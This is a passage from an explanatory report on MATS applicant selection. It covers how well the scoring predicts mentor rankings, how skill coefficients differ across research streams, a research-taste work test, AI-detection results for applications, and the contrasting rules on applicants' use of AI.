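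The exact weights hardly matter for prediction. MATS's own weights and five equal weights both had an AUC of 0.67. The fitted weights reached 0.71, but on the same data used to choose them. An applicant gains nothing from dividing their study time to match these percentages.

The differences between research areas are larger. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* fits a separate formula for each area. A coefficient of 0 means that a quality made no difference, and a positive one means that it improved an applicant's chances:

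| Quality | Interpretability | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which an applicant's odds are multiplied for each standard deviation of skill. For mathematics in interpretability, the factor is e^1.16, or about 3.2. If an applicant has a 7% chance, an otherwise identical applicant who is one standard deviation better at mathematics has about a 19% chance. For software engineering in oversight, the factor is about 1.6, which would raise a 9% chance to 14%.

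In the text of this report, mathematics is strongly negative for oversight, but the coefficient in its table is +0.15, a slight advantage. The table is more likely to be right, since the program that fitted the formula would have produced it directly. Mentors ranked only 41 people in interpretability, 60 in capability testing and 59 in oversight, so all the coefficients are imprecise. Nanda's stream is not included.

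These preferences suggest that a newcomer who wants to work on interpretability has more reason to study mathematics early than one who wants to build oversight systems. They don't show that mathematics makes anyone a better interpretability researcher, and the analysis could not check this because mentors had not yet rated this cohort's work in May 2026. Mentors may value mathematics because they have it themselves, or because applicants who are strong in it also come from universities where they could do research.

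The same limitation applies to the research-taste test, which comes closest to measuring what leads need. In the test, applicants assess a possible research direction in a scenario about nanobots. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people. Mentors ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the test, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who came near and 12% of those who fell below.

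The taste test's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.62 for the overall score for the same people. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so they probably measure different things, and using both could help. In MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the first part of the taste test to the overall score raised the AUC by 0.05, while adding the coding test raised it by 0.01. Both gains could be due to chance. The taste test might predict good research, or it might be another test that predicts only who gets in.

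### Rules on using AI in applications

AI assistants weaken any signal that depends on work done at home. In the research-taste test, MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average for applicants who exceeded expectations. Mentors ranked only three of the 24, apparently because they took the misuse into account.

For *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram marked at least one answer as very likely AI-generated for 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). On the most commonly answered essay, about the applicant's priorities among AI risks, mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer was flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer was not. Reviewers may have penalised AI text, or the applicants who relied on it may have had otherwise weaker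 applications.

A flag from Pangram is not proof, because the tool can wrongly flag people, particularly those who write in a second language and use AI to correct their English, according to the analysis. Running AI-written text through tools designed to make it look human does not reliably evade Pangram either. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago evaluation, found that Pangram still missed few passages altered this way, while GPTZero, a competing detector, missed about half or more in most cases.

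The May analysis recommended a more explicit policy, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* now has one for the January 2027 round. Applicants may not use language models to write any part of an application unless the form or work test allows it. MATS monitors for AI use and may disqualify people who break the rule.

In his 2025 round, by contrast, Nanda strongly recommended that applicants use language models for both code and writing. He wanted to see how well they would do research with the tools they would really use. Applicants were still responsible for the quality of everything they sent, and he said he would reject documents that read like careless AI output.

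Each rule suits what its test measures. An essay about an applicant's motives is worthless if a model invented them. A research task that banned AI would test a way of working that hardly anyone uses now. Someone applying to several streams may face both rules in the same week, so it helps to check which one applies before starting each test. Keeping drafts and notes would also help them answer a false accusation of breaking the rules.
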